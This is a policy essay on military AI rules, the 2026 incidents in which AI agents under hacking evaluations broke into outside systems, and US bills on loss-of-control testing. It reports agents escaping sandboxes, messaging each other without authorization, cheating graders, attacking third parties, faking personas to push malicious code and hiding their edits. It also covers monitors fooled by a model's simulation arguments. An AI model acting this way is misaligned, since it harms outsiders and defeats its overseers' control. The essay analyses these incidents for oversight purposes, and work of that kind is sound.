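The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, sets the current rules. It defines the four qualities it requires of military and intelligence AI. Steerability, for example, means that people can "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues the objectives they set. This is close to a definition of alignment and goes well beyond anything in Executive Order 14409.

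A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could still appear to meet most of these requirements.

| Requirement | Definition, in brief | How the intelligence model might do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required under given conditions | Passes, if the conditions resemble a test |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unexpected ones | Passes, if every variation still looks like a test |
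| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior toward set objectives | Seems to pass, because retraining improves its answers on tests |
| Controllability | People can monitor what it does and correct it | Fails, if anyone compares its reports with the original messages |

The memorandum's instruction on testing is also narrower than its list of requirements. Agencies must test AI systems to assure their confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, but not their steerability or controllability. An agency could therefore require both in a contract and never test for either. The omission may be careless drafting. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods, which could fill the gap. Officials may keep some of those methods secret, since the memorandum allows classified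 versions.

Other provisions seem to respond to the dispute with Anthropic, though Trump named no company. Agencies must make sure no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract terms.

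A military has good reason not to want a supplier who can switch off its equipment during a war. But the supplier may be the first to find a fault. If Anthropic or OpenAI learned from another customer that a model was hiding its mistakes, the company couldn't correct the Pentagon's copies until an official agreed. The Pentagon could reduce that delay by deciding in advance who can approve an urgent repair at night or during a battle.

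Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had written to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn about the risks of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the dangers if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

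### What the Pentagon buys and tests

Contracts soon reflected the demand for unrestricted use. By 1 May 2026, less than four months after Hegseth's strategy, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for "lawful operational use" of their tools on classified networks, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). The article also reports the Pentagon chief technology officer's claim that users of its GenAI.mil platform grew from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June. There is no comparable public evidence that the Pentagon has made any contract conditional on a test for scheming.

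The best evidence on testing comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) says that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each. Four said that no requirements for the system matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know.

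GAO carried out the survey in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's strategy and Trump's memorandum, and warned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. All ten respondents had taken at least one step toward proper governance, so the principles had some effect. But a team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system probably hasn't checked whether it behaves differently when unmonitored.

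The Pentagon's responsible AI council and division were supposed to help such teams, but the council didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganization. The Pentagon had planned to finish 76 percent of its 64 tasks by the end of fiscal year 2025, but had finished about 55 percent by April 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) also notes that officials counted finished tasks without measuring whether the AI had become more trustworthy. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

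Concerns about reliability and control have shaped what the Pentagon writes about AI much more than what it buys or how it tests. Classified testing could be better than the public record suggests, and the methods due in October may change practice. But officials changed contract language within months when they wanted fewer restrictions, so the slow progress on testing probably reflects priorities as much as bureaucracy.

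Outsiders may soon find it harder to check whether military AI is reliable and controllable. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, whose head, Cameron Stanley, said that "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes" (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's redesigned website names only Stanley and a deputy. Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who was in charge of Maven, the military's main AI platform for intelligence and command. A system is controllable only if someone has the authority to correct it, and a soldier who sees Maven make a dangerous mistake needs to know who that person is.

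The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports deadlines for implementation guidance, robotics careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none for testing. The command could still make it easier to set one standard for recall and shutdown across all the services' drones, if its commander decides to.

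### The people on the other end

A weapon that reliably carries out every order from its commander will also carry out an order to bomb a hospital. Reliability and control protect the commander from surprises, but they protect civilians only when the danger comes from a malfunction. Some of the questions from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) concern people who never chose to rely on these weapons, including civilians in countries that host American forces. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had studied how adversaries might provoke or exploit an accident.

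Military lawyers could fairly say that courts, discipline and the law of war already exist to deal with unlawful orders, but those safeguards have depended partly on soldiers who can refuse. A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. Fully obedient machines would remove that obstacle. Armed forces that fund alignment research will want models that follow orders, and may have little interest in models that openly refuse the worst ones.

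Better control could also make commanders more willing to use autonomous weapons. This is a drawback, but the Pentagon is already buying these weapons quickly, and unreliable ones would kill people nobody meant to attack. Alignment research seems worth doing even if one distrusts the generals, as long as other rules limit the orders they can give.

Keeping a person in the decision is one such rule. In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule works only if that person has accurate information and time to think. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move too fast for people to verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A president with sole authority to order a nuclear strike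 may still have to decide within minutes, using a model's assessment that omits the one message suggesting a false alarm.

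## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

Until 2026, most of the evidence that AI models would act against their operators' wishes came from staged experiments. That year, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real computer systems belonging to outsiders. In the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed, testers were measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. Nobody had told the models to attack the outsiders.

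Better isolation would largely solve the problem if faulty tests caused the break-ins, and security agencies know how to isolate systems. But if the models were at fault, similar break-ins could happen wherever a capable agent has a hard task and an open connection.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-known case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems that OpenAI gave to several models in July. The most active was a research model the company never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the problems had not been solved by any of its models, and that some may have no known solution.

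The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and agents on different problems weren't supposed to communicate. But they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. During training runs in May, agents had begun leaving one another messages there and found a way to reach the internet through it. In early July they overloaded the service. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

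Agents that were stuck on their problems looked elsewhere for the answers, which they suspected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might have. Using login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed and previously unknown flaws, they ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and took some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later, after an alert on its internal network. Agents had meanwhile gained full control of a research cluster on that network.

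Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking because they had read online that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

Some agents recognized that they were doing something wrong. One paused after noting that its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

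On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal and drew mainly security lessons. Five weeks later, it called the behavior misaligned and traced it to four patterns: cheating for reward, refusing to give up on seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorization, and adopting goals from other agents. Models had increasingly cheated by probing the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training had reinforced this behavior.

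OpenAI also found many problems with its own precautions. A team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand their significance. The company's monitoring system wasn't running on these tests. If the current version had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

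Those figures support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that this was primarily a security problem. But the ordinary controls restrained a tendency the model had picked up or strengthened in training, and they would have to work every time to contain it. The fairest reading is that flaws in both the model and the test contributed.

In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI still saw its problem as mostly prosaic and that its technical report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood did get some access, spending six days at OpenAI's offices.

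### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of tests, and later found a fourth from January. The same contractor had built all the tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

The models behaved quite differently. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It realized the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The test was badly at fault, although a careful human tester would have asked before attacking a real company.

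An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped once it discovered the mistake, but it continued in most reruns, so stopping in the original run may have been luck.

Claude Mythos 5's behavior worried the company most. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when it saw signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes noted that its next step would work either way. In reruns, it stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

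In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that view, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now blames two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. It still thinks isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the incidents, and that this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

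Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 also reached the internet during a hacking test and compromised a real organization. Moon (2026) reports in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta blamed an error by its evaluation partner. That error explains how the model got online but not why it attacked an outside organization.

### The British test

On the morning of 28 July, security staff at UK AISI noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, in 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

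In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes. It then created several fake people to press the volunteer who maintains the project to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

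The AISI incident was worse in one respect than Anthropic's own cases. Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that its models never tried to hide their actions or work with other agents. At AISI, the model hid its actions, and one agent left public notes and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own connections, by contrast, were accidental. AISI accepted much of the blame. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it had never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that the task had no legitimate solution. But AISI found the same conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

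Anthropic first responded that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By late October, the company was calling the model's behavior severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

### Replaying the attack

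*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study at AISI, tested whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. If it had, correcting the mistake should have stopped it from submitting the malicious code. During long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the submission, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. A simulator with no internet connection supplied the responses to the model's next actions.

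When asked directly after about four such statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

Telling the model the truth changed its answers, but its conduct changed only after a direct prohibition. This suggests that AISI's missing instruction mattered a good deal. It doesn't excuse the model, since a human tester would not need to be told to leave a stranger alone. The model also disobeyed in 3 of 25 runs, which is a lot, although with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent.

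Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers of the models they tested. For example, Mythos 5 cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers have such files. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was fake. All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue, whereas a careless model would probably make mistakes in both directions. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training favored conclusions that helped complete the task. They had no access to Anthropic's training data, so their evidence about the effect of training is indirect.

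The team then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking tests to see whether they would attack outsiders.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% of runs | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
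| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable version might expect it to succeed. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because, in 89 percent of its runs, the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

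### Why the newer Claude models did better

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5 in these tests. AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Anthropic thinks changes to its training are probably responsible for the newer models' better results. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI says it can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognizing a test of their behavior. Both explanations could be partly right, but AISI's caution seems justified, because Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs and the later Claude models did so much more often.

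The measured rates also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulation, where models could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. AISI's figures for those two newer models were 1 percent or less. A regulator could call the same model safe or dangerous depending on which result it read. Records of what the newer models do in ordinary work would be better evidence, but the companies hold most of them.

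### How the authorities classified the break-ins

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) counts respect for set limits as part of alignment, so by its standard Mythos 5 failed, whatever it believed about the maintainer. AISI attributed the incident to both alignment failures and weak containment, and worked on both. Because AISI was studying its own mistake, it had an interest in finding fault with the model, but it shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

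American authorities were slower to ask about the models' goals. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta on 7 August, two days after its disclosure, to ask about the company's safeguards, its containment, its ability to detect anomalies, and who could authorize weaker guardrails during tests (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Those are good questions, but a company could answer all of them without finding out why its model attacked anyone. Other members of Congress responded with bills.

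The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, treated the matter as a consumer protection issue. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A deception case mainly concerns whether a company told its customers the truth. A company could therefore face a deception claim for exaggerating the safety of a well-behaved model, but might avoid one if it sold a misaligned model and described its faults accurately. The people the agents attacked also weren't necessarily the companies' customers.

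The question for the European Commission is whether the companies met their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. It had already asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. That argument seems stronger for OpenAI's unreleased model than for Mythos 5, which Anthropic was already offering to customers in a more restricted form.

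AISI has examined the models' behavior most closely, but it can't give companies orders. The FTC and the Commission can, though misalignment matters to them only when it bears on a company's promises or legal duties. A security agency could have treated Mythos 5 as a threat because of its skills, access and persistence, without deciding what it intended.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House responded on 29 September 2026 by announcing an accord with AI companies, the same day as the "super intelligence" order. The accord asks companies to monitor the "alignment" of their models and to prevent unintended hacking.

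"Unintended hacking" fairly describes what happened that summer. Executive Order 14409 had dealt with people who use AI to break into computers, but it had not covered unintended hacking. The White House had previously used the word "alignment" for Chinese models that agreed with Communist Party talking points. In the accord, the word applies to American models and is much closer to its usual meaning.

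The accord has no enforcer, so each company can judge for itself whether it is doing enough. The summer's evidence shows that this is risky. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of its own incidents, the ones that review a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case. They were misled by the model's persuasive argument that it was in a simulation. A company could run such a monitor on every test, honestly report that it had found nothing, and meet the accord's request.

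The request also adds little to what the leading companies were already doing. By the end of August, OpenAI required monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they used tools in training or evaluation, and Anthropic had tightened its own monitoring. The accord may matter more for companies that had done less. The FTC might give it some force if a company told its customers that it monitored alignment and then didn't, but that would depend on what the company had promised and whether the agency was willing to bring a case.

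The accord made companies responsible for alignment but did not assign it to any government body. It gave CAISI, the obvious choice, no new instruction to test American models for misalignment.

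## Bills in Congress on loss-of-control testing

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the White House announced its accord. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in an Energy Department testing program, which would have to collect data on loss of control and scheming. Members of Congress have since proposed at least half a dozen alternatives, most of them after the break-ins of summer 2026 became public. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026.

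### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts as loss of control

Under the bill, a "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules set by its designers or operators
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without authorization
- operates beyond the scope that people intended
- pursues goals other than those that people intended
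- subverts oversight or shutdown
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity

The bill treats the pursuit of unintended goals, which most researchers would call misalignment, as a kind of loss of control. It also covers hijacked agents, unlike the definition of a control incident that NIST and two other agencies published in October 2026.

Only the last item requires any harm. Read literally, the definition covers a model that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200. It also covers a model that follows its developer's rules by refusing a company's order to help build a weapon, since the refusal is contrary to an operator's instruction.

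Such a broad definition would be a serious fault in a law that punished loss of control, but this bill only orders the Energy Department to measure how likely it is. The breadth suits measurement, but testers would still need their own scale of severity, or they would report an overlong essay in the same category as an escape. Congress would have to write a narrower definition for any binding limit.

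The bill defines scheming as behavior to deceive human designers or operators, for example by hiding "true capabilities and objectives". This definition clearly covers sandbagging, but it doesn't cover deceiving outsiders. During the British test, Mythos 5 invented several people to put pressure on a volunteer programmer who had neither designed nor operated it. That attack would not have counted as scheming, but it would still have counted as loss of control because it went well beyond the intended scope.

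### What developers would hand over

The bill applies to systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> total computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a different threshold, but it would take effect only if a congressional resolution approving it became law. The bill covers a company from the moment it takes steps to start a training run, so the program would include models that the company never intends to release, such as the research model that was most active in the attack on Hugging Face.

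A developer would have to provide the model's code, weights and training data on request, along with details of its design and training. This is far more than CAISI or the British institute can demand today. Testers could use the weights to examine a closed American model as thoroughly as a downloaded Chinese one. They could also search the training data for the cause of a fault. The British researchers who studied Mythos 5 never had its training data.

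A company that refused to take part, or released a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start the program and 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The department would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

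The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could hand over everything, receive a report that its model schemes against its operators, and still release the model the next day. But the bill also doesn't define "participate" or limit how long the tests can take. A department that wanted more power could decide that a developer hasn't participated until the testing is over, and then prolong the testing. Depending on who runs the department, the bill could lead to anything from a data-gathering exercise to an indefinite delay.

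The bill also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted. Such tests need scarce specialists and secure computers, so without a separate appropriation the department would have to take both from other work.

### The alternatives

The AI Security and Innovation Act is much milder. It would establish CAISI in law within NIST, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. The June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), lists the threats that the center should address, including tampering, data leaks, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. Each of these involves an attacker or a careless handler. The list doesn't mention loss of control, but the center could also assess any "flaw" that results from an AI system, and a determined director could use that word to cover loss of control.

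Testing under this bill would stay voluntary, and the director would have no regulatory power. The center would need a company's consent to publish information the company had given it, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company. The bill would give the center $20 million a year and establish it in law, so a hostile administration couldn't easily end it. Transformer reports that lawmakers wanted to authorize more, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told the site that the center could then do what it does now "but maybe a little bit better".

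In July, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Developers that failed to do so would be fined at least $100,000 a day after a one-week grace period. A board of experts at NIST, all with top-secret clearances, would determine which capabilities make a model dangerous. The bill's definitions don't mention loss of control, and they use the word "alignment" only for something that attackers might degrade.

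The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the same week, relies on private auditors. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors and write the rules for them. The bill lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident but doesn't define it, so a company would have to judge for itself whether it had lost control of a model. The bill also lists a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

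After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for containment rules in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since published a revised version of the bill, without Obernolte formally attached. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare it with two newer proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) and find that all three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model could go on sale. Two Democrats and a Republican outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside the companies.

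The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on control. CAISI could order developers to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the act could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would have covered Hugging Face.

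A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the most advanced AI systems rather than test them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would still face the problem of measurement, because someone would have to test models for those traits.

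| Bill | Who would test | Treatment of loss of control | Main power | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Named and defined broadly | No release without taking part | Introduced September 2025; sponsors still seeking a vote a year later |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, renamed | Not named | None; testing is voluntary | House committee considered it in June 2026 |
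| Secure A.I. Development Act | NSA | Not in the definitions | Access 21 days before release | Referred to a Senate committee in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private auditors | Named but not defined | Audits and incident reports | Trahan has published a revision |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | CAISI could require human oversight | Commerce secretary can block a model | Discussion draft |
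| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new department | Bans superintelligence and its precursors | Prohibition | Introduced September 2026 |

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not have needed a license, and that the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That would rarely be possible to prove about a model that hides its faults. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went well beyond the draft. He called for mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build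 the next one.

Congress has already legislated once on highly advanced AI. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. The committee plans for the military's own use of AI and has no authority over what companies release.

### The accounting model again

The accounting model that fell below the NSA's hacking threshold is a useful case for judging these bills. It invented missing figures and edited its log to hide this, but it almost never did so when a task looked like a test.

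Warner's bill and Executive Order 14409 would both miss the bookkeeping model because they select models by their dangerous skills, which don't include bookkeeping. The FRONTIER Act would cover the company if it was large enough, and an auditor would visit every year. But the company probably wouldn't have to report the false figures as a critical incident, because the model deceived its customers' reviewers, not its developer, and falsified accounts at a few hospitals would fall far short of the billion-dollar threshold. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the center could test the model only if the company agreed.

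The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover the model if its training had used enough computing power. Editing the log to mislead reviewers is scheming by almost any reading, and inventing figures is contrary to instructions. The Energy Department's testers would look for both behaviors, though a model that behaves well when it recognizes a test could escape detection. The bill has the most useful definition, but it provides almost no power to act on a result, and the testers couldn't stop the release even if they found either behavior. Warner's compulsory access rule would not cover the model.

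### Energy, the NSA or Commerce

The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it has scientists with security clearances, classified computers and long experience of guarding secrets. For three decades those scientists have also vouched for weapons without exploding any, relying on simulation and tests of the parts. Judging how an AI model would behave in a situation that nobody can safely stage is a similar problem. But the department lacks a record of testing models for deception, and most of the staff who know how to do it would have to come from elsewhere.

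The NSA's hacking specialists could judge a model's ability to break into networks better than anyone else in government. Under Warner's bill, companies that run power grids and hospitals could also test a new model against copies of their own systems before its release. These tests are valuable, but they measure only what a model can do. Most people would consider a model that keeps attacking after it should have stopped a hazard, but some NSA operators might want one because the agency also breaks into foreign networks.

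Both agencies work in secret, and the case for secrecy is stronger here than critics of classification usually admit. A published test can end up in the next model's training data, and the model may then recognize it. If testers found that a model could escape from a common kind of sandbox, a detailed report would help the next model escape too. But secrecy would also keep results from researchers outside government, who have found many of the known ways in which models deceive people and can't explain or repair a fault they haven't heard of. A sensible rule would keep the test questions secret and publish the findings, including the model's name. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for classified testing and a report to the developer, and requires a plan for Congress, but it doesn't require publishing results for particular models.

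The newest bills have settled on the Commerce Department, probably because it has CAISI, whose staff include alignment specialists and already work with the companies under voluntary agreements. Commerce's weakness is that it exists to promote growth, and Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments for that reason. The commerce secretary, who would decide whether to block an American model, has already used CAISI's findings on DeepSeek to promote American AI.

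Moving the center to another department wouldn't remove the conflict, though. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the NSA and the Pentagon want the models for their own work. Any department with enough expertise to test a frontier model is likely to be a customer or partner of the company that made it, so the legal protections matter more than which department houses the center. Those protections are weak in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the entire office in one line of its definitions, with several sets of rules due within 180 days. A fixed term for the under secretary would be an obvious addition, since the White House removed a CAISI director in four days.

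Private auditors and embedded government evaluators may both struggle to stay independent of the companies they check. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would choose the firm that checks whether it follows its own safety plan, and could pay that firm. The bill forbids the developer and the auditor from holding a financial stake in each other, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Government evaluators who work beside a company's engineers every day may come to share the engineers' views or hope for a much better-paid job at the company. But they would also learn far more than an inspector who visits once a year. Rotating them between companies might reduce these risks while keeping most of that benefit.

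The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* offers a way to combine the agencies' strengths. It proposes a much larger CAISI inside Commerce rather than a separate agency. The enlarged center would test AI models for deception and power-seeking as well as weapons-related capabilities, and its director could take urgent warnings directly to the president. It would run less sensitive tests on the Energy Department's computers and build its own isolated facility for the more sensitive ones. The memo puts the cost at $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

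The facility is expensive because a government computer holding the weights of every leading American model would be one of the most attractive targets in the world for foreign spies. The memo argues that holding the weights would be an unacceptable risk unless the center's computer could withstand attacks by a hostile state. That is a problem for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and for Warner's, since both would let the government obtain weights. Testing at the company's own site, as the SAFE AI Act envisages, avoids making another copy of the weights.

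Commerce, using the Energy Department's computers, looks like the best available host for loss-of-control testing. People who know how to test for deception are the scarcest resource, and Commerce's CAISI already has some. But Commerce would be a poor choice if Congress left CAISI without a duty to publish or protection from the secretary it advises. The Energy Department might well be better in that case, because it does less to promote Silicon Valley's products abroad.

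A smaller group of bills would create powers to shut down AI models instead of requiring tests. A bipartisan House bill from Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The department could use this power only after someone had noticed a problem, and an order would not stop copies of the model that the company no longer controls.

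### Licensing, missing tests and open models

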